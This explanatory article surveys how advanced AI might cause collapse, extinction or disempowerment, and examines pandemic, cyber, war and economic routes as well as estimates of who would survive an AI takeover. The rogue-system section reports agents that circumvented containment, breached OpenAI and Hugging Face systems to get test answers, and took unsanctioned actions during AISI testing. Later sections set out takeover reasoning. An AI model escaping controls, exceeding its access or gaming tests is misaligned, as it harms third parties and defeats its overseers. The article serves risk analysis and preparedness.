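# Societal collapse and survival in the debate on advanced AI risk, and how people prepare

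## What do collapse, extinction and survival mean in this debate?

A global catastrophe is an event that seriously damages human well-being across the world, whether or not humanity recovers. Research on global catastrophic risk covers events that could do this, such as pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid strikes and, more recently, advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Much of the writing concerns human extinction, where nobody survives. Most people would live through a wide range of less severe disasters, and in those it matters a great deal whether governments have grain reserves, towns can pump water without the grid, and households have supplies at home. Prepping means storing supplies, learning skills or securing a place to live in expectation of a breakdown of normal services. Other people expect upheaval but change little in their lives. The preparedness gap is the difference between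 the disruption they say they expect and what they do about it.

AI complicates the subject because its possible outcomes differ so much. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, might go well. It might also disrupt societies, cause them to collapse, kill everyone, or leave everyone alive but with no say in anything. People who group the bad outcomes under one label, such as "the end of the world", tend to misunderstand each other when they argue about how likely it is and whether storing food would help.

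### Catastrophe, collapse and extinction

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its long-term potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual form. His paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth, or the permanent and drastic loss of what that life could have become. Extinction has to be premature to count because, as the philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the heat death of the universe will eventually end humanity anyway.

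Toby Ord, also a philosopher at Oxford, has a shorter definition, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", which the online essay *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes beside Bostrom's. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) sorts the cases by the kind of future humanity gets stuck in: a world without people (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or a world whose civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value (unrecoverable dystopia).

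A paper of October 2026 applies the same thinking to AI. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, name three endpoints:

- Human extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. A disaster that kills billions falls short of it, and so, strictly, does one that leaves the survivors unable to have children.
- Irreversible civilisational collapse means that humanity permanently loses the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilisation, though people may still be alive.
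- Permanent human disempowerment means that humanity loses its influence over where civilisation is going, along with every realistic way of getting it back. People might stay healthy and rich throughout.

The endpoints can overlap. A society could rebuild its power stations after a collapse and find that it no longer controls them.

Civilisational collapse, when not described as "irreversible", means the loss, across most of the world, of the institutions and infrastructure that supply food, power, health care and order. Recovery means regaining industry and functioning institutions, which need not resemble the present ones. Historians use "collapse" for much smaller and slower changes. An essay in the magazine Aeon describes the end of the classic Maya civilisation as lasting three centuries, from about 750 to 1050, during which mortality rose by 10 to 15 per cent and some cities emptied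 while other areas flourished. A collapse in one region is weak evidence of what would happen if most of the world lost its food and power supply together.

### Three cases

If the electricity failed across one continent for a month, water pumps would stop, hospitals would run out of fuel, and a great many people could die. This would be neither a civilisational collapse nor an existential catastrophe. EA Forum's *Civilizational collapse*, an entry on a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, requires a drastic decline across essentially the entire world and over an extended period. The blackout meets neither condition, and other continents could send fuel, grain and spare parts. This classification would change if engineers could not restart the grid for years and countries that depended on the continent's exports then began to fail. Whether the blackout counts as a global catastrophe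 depends on how much of the harm spreads through trade.

A pandemic that killed half of humanity would be a global catastrophe by any definition. In *The Precipice* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview about his book, Ord mentions one proposed threshold, the death of 10 per cent of all people in a single disaster. It is harder to say whether the pandemic would also be a collapse. Under the definition in the EA Forum's entry, a drastic fall in population is enough, so it would count if the population stayed low. Under a definition based on institutions and infrastructure, it would not count if the survivors kept the power stations and hospitals running.

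The nearest precedent for a pandemic that kills half the world's population is the Black Death. By Ord's account, it killed between a quarter and a half of the people in Europe, and perhaps one in ten worldwide, without a collapse of civilisation. That gives some reason to think civilisation could survive such a pandemic today, although modern cities rely on food from far away, while medieval Europeans ate mostly what grew nearby. About four billion people would remain, roughly the world population of the mid-1970s, which is far from extinction. The pandemic would become an existential catastrophe if the survivors never managed to rebuild, or if something else wiped them out while they were weak.

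The last case is disempowerment, the loss of human influence over the course of civilisation. It can happen without collapse or deaths, in a prosperous world where people no longer decide anything. Sienicki and Sienicki describe one route, in which people hand decisions to automated systems that seem more capable or reliable. Each handover looks reasonable, but together they weaken the institutions through which anyone could object, though parliaments might still meet. People can delegate a lot of work and keep their authority if they can still challenge decisions, change the systems' objectives and revise the whole arrangement. Sienicki and Sienicki treat the permanent loss of these abilities as existential when it is extensive enough to curtail humanity's future.

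Ord's categories fit this case less well. He defines dystopia as a world with little or no value, and a world whose people are comfortable and contented arguably has more value than that. The closest category in Bostrom's scheme is "flawed realization", where humanity reaches its technological peak but in a way that is dismal and beyond repair. Bostrom says that applying this category requires a value judgement. Whether this case is a catastrophe therefore depends on whether self-government has value beyond people's comfort. Someone who cares only about welfare may not consider it one.

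### Why recovery decides the ranking

By the usual definition, given in the EA Forum's *Existential catastrophe*, a collapse is existential only if it is global and irreversible, and a global collapse that humanity can reverse is a global catastrophe. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* had already separated "endurable" risks, where people can recover or find ways to cope, from "terminal" ones in 2002.

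The reasoning behind it draws on a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes. It compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the surviving 1 per cent could have descendants for as long as the planet stays habitable. He believed most people would disagree. Bostrom calculates that if Earth supports a billion people at a time for another billion years, that makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of about a century each. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) is then worth a hundred million lives in expectation. On this arithmetic, a collapse would destroy nearly all of the future if it were permanent, but only a tiny fraction if it were repaired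 within three centuries.

The rule also means that anyone who predicts permanent collapse must explain why survivors would not rebuild. Bostrom thinks one might expect them to do so eventually, even after a global thermonuclear war. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a failure to recover by a particular date does not show whether a collapse is permanent. Two collapses could look identical for a generation and still belong in different categories, and the people living through them could not tell which kind theirs was.

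*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects to how this ranking treats catastrophes that aren't existential. In Bostrom's 2002 scheme, mass suffering across the planet belongs to a lesser category if humanity outlives it, and genocide cannot be an existential risk by definition, because it strikes one people and not the whole species. Bostrom's 2013 paper remarks that the world wars and the Holocaust "scarcely register" on a graph of world population. His point is that existential catastrophes are bad in a different way because they destroy the future, but the remark does make billions of deaths look secondary.

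The objection has less force against the definitions than against the ranking. Someone can deny that four billion deaths are an existential catastrophe without thinking that those deaths matter any less. The ranking requires further premises, and Bostrom states them. He assumes that the value of lives adds up and that a life counts the same whether the person already exists or their existence depends on future choices. Many people would reject the second premise. *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, a study of public attitudes, describes a view on which extinction is bad mainly because it kills the people now alive. By that measure, extinction is about twice as bad as the pandemic above.

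The critics' case is strongest on priorities. Bostrom proposes a rule of thumb, "maxipok", that altruists should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Under that rule, a programme to feed people through a famine ranks low if humanity would recover anyway, however many lives it saves. But Bostrom says the rule is not absolutely valid, since other moral ends exist.

### Prevention, response and resilience

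*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, a 2020 paper by the Oxford researchers Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, sorts defences against extinction by the stage at which they work. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to start, response stops it from growing into a global one, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from ending in extinction. Against a pandemic, laboratory safety is prevention, early quarantine is response, and a remote community that can feed itself is resilience.

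A threat has to get through every layer, so its chance of causing extinction is a product:

p = c × g × e

The chance of extinction, p, is the product of three factors: c, the chance that the threat causes a catastrophe; g, the chance that the catastrophe becomes global; and e, the chance that the global catastrophe causes extinction. With invented values of 20, 50 and 10 per cent, p is 1 per cent. Halving any factor halves p, so it makes sense to spend on whichever is cheapest to halve. For a large asteroid, g is close to 1 and nobody can do much about it, which leaves lowering c by deflecting the asteroid and lowering e by securing food production. Where each layer of defence has a decent chance of working, diminishing returns favour spending on all of them, at least if the budget is large enough.

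Most discussion of survival is about resilience. Some resilience already exists because people live scattered over the planet, some out of contact for months at a time and some with several years of stored food. People could deliberately add to it by creating refuges, which are places stocked and isolated so that a group inside could survive a global catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite an argument that new refuges would add little, since isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already provide some of the same protection. They also say collapse could slowly lead to extinction, because civilisation might never recover, or might recover in a weaker form and then succumb to a later threat. They call the likelihood of such a permanent loss an open question.

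Their formula covers extinction only, as they acknowledge. Sienicki and Sienicki have a broader one, which in simplified notation reads:

P(existential) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential without catastrophe)

"Catastrophe" here means an AI-mediated disaster on the scale of civilisation, and Q is the chance of avoiding all three endpoints once it has happened. Food reserves and refuges can raise Q. The prosperous world in which people are powerless belongs in the last term, where reserves and refuges don't help. There may also be no obvious moment to start responding, since nothing has visibly gone wrong.

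### Misaligned AI and AI takeover

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its makers did not intend. For example, a company might train a system to reduce customer complaints, and the system might learn to make complaining harder. An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems hold decisive power over the world against human wishes. Misalignment could lead to takeover because a system may achieve its goal better, whatever that goal is, if it has more resources and freedom to act and nobody switches it off. The system would not have to be conscious or hate people. Sienicki and Sienicki stress, however, that a capable system need not seek power, and that much depends on the constraints around it. An AI system could also cause disaster without being misaligned, by doing exactly what a malicious user asks.

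A takeover could end in extinction, in collapse, or in the disempowerment of a population that stays alive and fed. People can also be disempowered without a takeover, by agreeing to hand over control. The takeover hardest to survive is one in which an AI agent sets out to kill everyone so that nobody can interfere with its objectives. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues class this as an "agency risk", where a deliberate actor tries to reach every last person and may anticipate the survivors' plans. Unlike a virus, such an actor could search for people hiding in bunkers.

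In 2020 they also classed this scenario as an "unseen" risk, because they knew of no machine-learning algorithm that could behave that way. Concern then grew quickly, and in 2023 many leading technologists signed an open letter that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By 2026 researchers had actual agents to examine. Sienicki and Sienicki, writing in October, cite an assessment from that year by Bengio and colleagues of AI agents that plan, use tools and work through long tasks. Incidents with such agents also occurred that year. Since people now study the danger in advance, "unseen" no longer seems the right label, and under the 2020 scheme it looks more like an accident risk, the class that includes a nuclear war started by a faulty warning system. Sienicki and Sienicki still caution that many of the proposed scenarios depend on capabilities nobody has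 yet demonstrated, or on conditions that may never arise.

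## How could advanced AI cause a breakdown that people live through?

Many of the disasters that people fear from AI would leave most of humanity alive but without services it depends on, such as running water, stocked shops and hospital care. The writer Ben Norman calls such scenarios the "messy middle", because things go badly wrong but a household's own preparations still help. AI could cause them in at least five ways: a pandemic that someone starts with its help, cyberattacks on infrastructure, a war, unrest after rapid economic change, or a system that does damage on its own before anyone contains it. Researchers have tested parts of the pandemic and cyberattack routes, and a small version of the fifth happened in July 2026. The war and unrest routes rest mostly on argument.

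### The chain from first failure to breakdown

Sienicki and Sienicki break a catastrophe into steps, because evidence for one step is not evidence for the whole sequence. First comes a hazard, such as a system that misbehaves or a user who means harm. Its effects reach the real world and spread. People try to intervene and fail, and the damage grows to the scale of a civilisation. If the survivors then fail to recover, the outcome is existential; otherwise, it is a breakdown that people live through. Some of these steps can happen at the same time, and a disaster can skip some of them.

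Several services can fail together because they share a weakness, which engineers call a common-mode failure. Failure can also pass from one service to the next. If the electricity goes out, the phones stop working, so lorry drivers don't get their orders and food doesn't arrive. Repair crews who can't call each other also take longer to restore the phones. A country can have enough engineers, generators and grain and still be unable to get them where they are needed.

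Shared weaknesses make services more likely to fail together. Suppose that the power grid and the payment system each have a 10 per cent chance of failing in a given year (the numbers are invented). If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 per cent. If each can fail only through the same piece of software, and a fault in it always stops both, the chance is 10 per cent. The expected number of failures is 0.2 in both cases, so anyone who assesses the services separately overlooks the greater risk of a double failure, which is much harder to repair.

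### An AI-assisted pandemic

A pandemic is a useful example because researchers have studied several of the steps by which it could cause a breakdown. Someone could use an AI model to make a pathogen that they could not have made alone. The disease spreads, health authorities fail to contain it, and vital workers, such as those who run water plants, farms and power stations, lack protective equipment. So many of them fall ill, look after relatives or stay away out of fear that services fail. Recovery should at least be easier than after a war, because a disease does not destroy power stations.

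The link most in doubt is the first, that AI gives a would-be attacker much help that the internet doesn't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had eight weeks to work through five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. The staff who judged the results did not know who was in which group.

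Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks. The gap was widest in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded against 55.3 per cent of the other group, but even that difference fell just short of statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success in a typical task by about 1.4. The 95 per cent credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. People with AI also tended to get further before they got stuck. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

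This is only mildly reassuring. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish, but so few did that the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. A real attempt would be harder, because it would also involve obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which the trial left out. But the models date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

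The participants were also beginners. People with some university training in biology may gain more from AI because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). The review also cites a 2026 study of eight sets of computer-based tasks, in which novices with an LLM were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. With the models in these studies, AI seems to have helped beginners much more on computer-based tasks than in laboratory work. Neither study measures how far a disease would spread or whether services would survive it.

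The closest work on how a pandemic could lead to such a breakdown comes from ALLFED, which researches how to feed people in global disasters. In *Developing back-up plans to protect vital sectors in catastrophic pandemics*, Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues (2026) interviewed experts, reviewed existing plans, and estimated how much high-grade protective equipment would be available and how much workers would need. They made these estimates with Monte Carlo simulations, which repeat a calculation many times with different plausible inputs. In an earlier version, *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (2025), they concluded that the equipment countries could quickly obtain would fall far short. They fear that mass labour shortages would then cause cascading failures in food and water supply.

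It is less clear how many workers would stay away. During the Covid pandemic, Good Morning America reported that 37 employees of the company that runs New York's grid were living in trailers and motorhomes at its sites to keep the power on. During the Ebola epidemic of 2014, by contrast, many West African farmers died or fled, and crops rotted in the fields. Covid was far less deadly than the pandemics Mulhall and colleagues have in mind, so the New York example is weak evidence of what people would do if going to work meant a serious chance of dying.

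This chain of events could be stopped at several points. The ALLFED researchers propose, among other measures, safe housing for workers at their workplaces, as in New York. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would rather stop an attacker before an outbreak. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that the best place to do this is at the sale of dangerous materials and equipment, because the same checks work whether or not the buyer used AI.

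### Cyberattacks on infrastructure

In the cyber route, attackers use AI to break into the networks of companies that supply power, water or payments. When one service stops, others that rely on it stop too, and repair crews can't keep up. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can carry out the break-in, using simulated networks called "cyber ranges". One range, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step attack on a company that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that the Anthropic model was the first to finish the range, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average.

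The model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the technology that runs physical equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a month later a newer version finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. AISI also measures cyber tasks by how long they take a human, and tracks the length of task that the best models complete 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and both newer models then improved faster than that trend.

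These are large gains, but the ranges are easier to attack than real networks. The attacker starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI therefore cannot say whether the model could attack a well-defended system. Even a successful attack on one company would not cause a collapse. Attackers would have to disable many operators, which use different equipment, and keep them down for longer than repairs would normally take. This is the most doubtful step in this route to collapse, but it becomes less doubtful if many operators come to depend on the same software or AI model, because one fault could then stop them all.

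Attackers may soon have models that only a few organisations control today. AISI found that in 2025, open-weight models, which anyone can download, were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in cyber capability. The gap has since narrowed, though AISI does not claim that open-weight models will match the jumps of spring 2026 as quickly.

Most of the defences are ordinary, such as installing security updates, limiting who has access, and keeping logs. AI can also help. Over two weeks, AISI staff used several leading models to look for errors in a test copy of their research platform, and found and fixed several real problems. If attackers get through anyway, a water company that can still run its pumps by hand can keep supplying water while its computers are down.

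### War

AI could also contribute to a war without deciding to start one. Suppose an automated system flags a possible missile launch. Officers have less time to check the report than they used to, because the other side's forces have also become faster. They raise their alert level, the other side thinks they are preparing to attack, and each side's response seems to confirm the other's fears. The war that follows destroys power stations and ports and cuts off trade, so countries far from the fighting also run short of food and fuel.

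Sienicki and Sienicki cite research by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute on several parts of this scenario, including misperception, competitive pressure and shorter decision times. Nobody knows how much weight leaders would give to a machine's warning when the alternative is to wait, and no randomised trial could test it. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest preserving time for verification and human judgement before any irreversible step.

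Rivalry over AI may be dangerous in itself. Jedlička notes in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that the United States sees leadership in AI as a way to keep its military dominance, while China is investing heavily in AI research, partly for military purposes. If one government believed its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, it might act before the technology existed. Even Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject most talk of AI catastrophe, agree that military AI is a concern and leave it out of their argument.

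### Unrest after rapid economic change

AI could cause an economic breakdown if firms used it to replace a large share of their workers within a few years. Household incomes and tax revenue would fall just as more people needed help. Strikes, riots or political paralysis could then interrupt services that depend on public money and on people turning up for work. AI could also cause a financial breakdown if many companies relied on similar systems that made the same bad decision at the same time.

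Expectations alone could cause a breakdown. Jedlička uses the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank run, in which customers who believe their bank is failing withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. People who expect AI to make their jobs or savings worthless might likewise do damage by acting on that belief, whether or not it is true.

The main uncertainty is speed. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. These figures are weak evidence about the present, because they are two years old and the technology has improved a great deal since, but trying a tool is still different from reorganising work around it.

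Unrest would also have to become severe enough to stop services, and history gives some reason to doubt that it would. The Industrial Revolution brought harsh working conditions, inequality and new political movements, but industrial society kept growing. Unrest seems more dangerous when combined with another crisis, because a government that has lost money and public trust would find it harder to run a quarantine or ration fuel. Strengthening social safety nets, which Narayanan and Kapoor recommend in any case, would help with both problems. Regulators can also learn from smaller shocks. After the "Flash Crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, they introduced new limits such as circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too fast.

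### A rogue system

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of a test in which they were working on their own through a series of cybersecurity tasks. The test ran under reduced safeguards, with controls that were supposed to keep the agents off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around those controls and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, as well as the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased internal research model was mainly responsible.

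The agents were trying to get the answers to the test. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's own investigation told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. Nobody lost power, water or food. The incident is therefore not evidence that AI systems would try to disable a society, or that they could. But it involved the first links of the chain. A hazard arose in one organisation, had real effects and spread to others, and the people in charge were slow to intervene.

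Perhaps the most worrying part of the Hugging Face intrusion is how slowly OpenAI reacted. The behaviour that led to it had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026). OpenAI's technical report acknowledges that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison reconstructs from a conference talk how OpenAI learned that it was responsible. By his account, it found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that they no longer worked.

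Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis of the incident. But OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Most of what is known about the missed warnings in the weeks before comes from OpenAI itself.

The UK institute, AISI, had the same problem as OpenAI. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine cyber test. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters to find out what they could do. Most users would not work under these conditions, but someone with bad intentions might try to recreate them.

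To cause a breakdown, a rogue system would have to reach equipment that people depend on and keep operating while its owners tried to stop it. Whether any system could do that is an open question. A test agent is easy to switch off because nobody relies on it, but switching off a system that schedules deliveries for half a country's supermarkets could itself empty the shelves. Sienicki and Sienicki note that an organisation can have both the legal authority and the physical means to stop a system and still hesitate, because it has no other way to do the work. Narrow permissions limit the damage a system can do, and a fallback that staff have practised makes shutting it down less disruptive. If nobody could contain the system, the result would be a takeover, in which far more people might die.

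### Breakdown by small steps

Some researchers think that AI could undermine a society without any single disaster. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) call their version gradual disempowerment. In Jedlička's summary, AI systems become better than human experts in one field after another. Employers need fewer workers, AI produces more and more of culture, and governments rely on automated administration that works well but no longer needs citizens' participation. Institutions slowly stop serving human interests, even if nothing breaks down, and beyond some point people can't reverse this.

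The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) describes how harms from AI could accumulate until society collapses. Her "perfect storm" combines manipulation, insecurity (including cyberattacks and biological threats), surveillance and loss of trust, economic destabilisation, and violations of rights. Society could survive any one of these, but together they weaken the institutions that normally absorb shocks. Eventually, an event that a healthier society would have withstood triggers an irreversible collapse. If recovery were still possible, her scenario would be a breakdown that people live through, and it would resemble several of the five routes happening slowly and at the same time.

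In his August 2026 critique, Jedlička objects that both scenarios leave out how societies absorb technology. Their feedback loops only make things worse. People lose their jobs, privacy and influence, yet they don't organise, strike, pass laws or refuse to use the products. He finds this historically implausible. Citing the historian Alex Roland, he compares inventing a technology to opening a door that people can then decide whether to walk through. Some countries might adopt AI quickly and others hardly at all, and trends could stall or reverse.

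Jedlička is right that a scenario without resistance is incomplete. This matters most for the claim that people would lose control permanently, because every serious attempt to regain it would have to fail. His argument is less reassuring about ordinary breakdowns, since the major social conflict he thinks these scenarios underestimate can also interrupt services. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society caused by people expecting and fighting over powerful AI, possibly before it arrives. His argument therefore makes a smooth slide into powerlessness look less likely and a period of turmoil more likely. He does not estimate either probability, and he treats his historical analogies as illustrations.

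### Would slow adoption and resilience be enough?

Narayanan and Kapoor make the broadest case against all these routes. They regard AI as a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet, which they think is compatible with very large effects. They expect those effects to come slowly because, after a technology is invented, somebody has to build useful products with it, and people and organisations have to change how they work. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, the gains from electricity still hardly appeared in productivity statistics, because factories had to be redesigned around it. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. One AI tool for detecting sepsis seemed accurate in its developer's tests, but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

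If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, societies will have decades to notice problems and respond. They want to use that time to build resilience, meaning the capacity to limit harm when something goes wrong. They think most protections should be outside the AI model, such as email filters, well-defended infrastructure and checks on dangerous purchases. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, because society would then depend on a few models and a flaw in one could affect everyone. They also consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, arguing that an organisation would not hand important decisions to a system that had failed at less important ones.

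Sienicki and Sienicki argue that institutions can adapt, but that their past success doesn't show they will adapt to AI in time. Aviation, medicine and nuclear power all became safer as regulators and engineers learned from experience. Institutions can still fall behind if AI systems change faster than people can test them and update the safeguards. AISI estimated a doubling time of under five months for cyber tasks, which is much shorter than most legislation takes. Safeguards may still keep up, since existing rules may already cover a new system and a company can delay its release.

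Narayanan and Kapoor hold that risks come mainly from deployment, so progress in the laboratory is not in itself the danger. But the model that did most of the damage in the Hugging Face incident was still in the laboratory. Nobody had given it access to another company's systems on the basis of good behaviour in earlier tests. It got in by itself, which counts against their account of how models gain dangerous access. The incident fits better with their advice that protection should not depend on the model or its developer, because the credentials had already stopped working by the time OpenAI asked for them to be revoked.

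Slow adoption of AI may hold back defenders more than attackers. A criminal group needs only one working copy of a model and doesn't have to get approval from a safety committee. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations like hospitals and water companies adopt new technology late, and for good reasons. They would answer that many of the best defences are old ones that need no AI, and that governments should give defenders incentives to adopt it where it helps. Both points are sensible, but somebody has to pay for the defences and incentives in advance, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention the long-standing complaint that governments massively underinvest in preventing pandemics.

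## Would anyone survive an AI takeover?

People might well survive an AI takeover, though some think everyone would die, and nobody has strong evidence either way. Ryan Greenblatt gives the most detailed estimate in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He guesses that if misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power, about half of the people now alive would die, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25 per cent.

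Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that in September 2026 researchers at Anthropic publicly acknowledged a "non-zero" chance that AI will kill off humanity within a decade. "Non-zero" could mean almost any probability, partly because it combines the chance of a takeover with the chance that a takeover kills everyone. If the chance of a takeover is 20 per cent (an invented figure) and Greenblatt is right about the chance that it kills everyone, the chance of extinction through a takeover is 5 per cent.

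### The argument that everyone dies

The argument for total extinction has three premises:

1. People are a threat to the AI, or they are in its way.
2. The AI has the means to kill everyone.
3. It has no reason to spare them.

People could threaten an AI by switching it off or by building a rival. *But why would the AI kill us?*, which defends the argument, mentions the risk that people would build new AIs as a reason to kill them early. People could also be in the way. An AI that wanted more computing power might build factories and power plants until they boiled the oceans or used up the biosphere for material.

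But an AI has much less to fear from people once it has won. The threat they pose is mainly a reason to kill them during the takeover, when the AI is also least able to kill everybody. Greenblatt points out that it may even want human allies at that stage. People could be in the AI's way for longer, but this endangers them most if the AI wants to expand fast, and it may not. That possibility is less reassuring if several AI systems share power, because one that wants to expand fast is enough to put people in danger unless the others stop it.

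### Could an AI kill everyone?

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, tested the second premise in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They studied whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. The scientist, Michael Vermeer, describes the project in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American.

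Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. There are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs.

The researchers found extinction by pandemic harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. The researchers thought lethality close to 100 per cent was probably achievable, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them too to cause extinction. The researchers could not say whether this was likely, but they could not rule it out, according to passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out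 humanity* (2025).

Deliberate damage to the climate came closest to refuting the researchers' hypothesis. Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, perhaps at the poles, but industrial quantities of much more potent greenhouse gases could leave none. They called this "a true extinction threat", but found it unclear what AI would contribute.

In every scenario, the AI would need the goal of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and a way to keep running without human maintainers. RAND concluded that extinction was not plausible in these scenarios unless an actor intended it, and that even such an actor would face large obstacles. Vermeer accepts that someone could build an AI that met all four conditions, perhaps without meaning to.

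These findings are more reassuring about an AI that attacks a world still run by people than about one that has already taken over. After a takeover, the AI controls the physical systems and has little need to hide. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* adds that it could have billions of years to carry out its plan. Historical genocides show that whoever controls a population can kill it with simple technology.

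An AI that still relied on people to run power stations and data centres would shut itself down by killing them, so it would have to keep many of them alive until robots could do the work. But RAND examined only three hazards, which did not include industrial expansion that makes the planet uninhabitable. Such expansion could kill everyone even if the AI did not intend it to. The second premise therefore looks doubtful for the AI systems of 2025 but much more plausible for an AI that has held power for a century.

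### Would it have a reason to spare them?

Greenblatt mainly disputes the third premise, as the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano did before him. In a reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano wrote that a takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but that this was "more like a 50% than a 99% chance". He argued that an AI might care slightly about people, as most people do about weaker creatures, and that this could be enough for it to spare them.

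It could be enough because keeping people alive would take few resources. Greenblatt thinks it would delay an AI's industrial expansion by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. He estimates that it would use well under a billionth of all the resources the AI could eventually reach in space. For comparison, a billionth of the world's annual economic output is roughly $100,000.

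Preserving the Earth would take more resources than preserving its inhabitants, though probably still less than a billionth of the AI's resources. An AI that cared very little about people might therefore destroy the biosphere and keep them in a shelter. It might also keep them only as digital copies of their minds, which would take even fewer resources. Greenblatt counts this as death for anyone who would object to it on reflection.

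An AI might give up even this much because training gave it some concern for people, or because someone else made it worthwhile. If the AI later met aliens who wanted humanity to survive, it could gain something from them by having kept people alive. Greenblatt also considers trades between parties who can never communicate and who each act on a prediction of what the other would do. He thinks it would be enough if a tiny fraction of the powerful beings in the universe cared about human survival, but he does not work out these mechanisms in detail.

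He puts the chance that an AI has at least a small motivation to keep people alive at about 85 per cent. He allows about a 20 per cent chance that a small motivation isn't enough. An impatient AI might refuse even a month's delay, several AIs might be competing too closely for any of them to slow down, or an AI might never act on such a minor goal. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives 0.68, or about a 70 per cent chance that a small motivation exists and is sufficient. After some adjustments, including for AIs that care a lot, he estimates a 25 per cent chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

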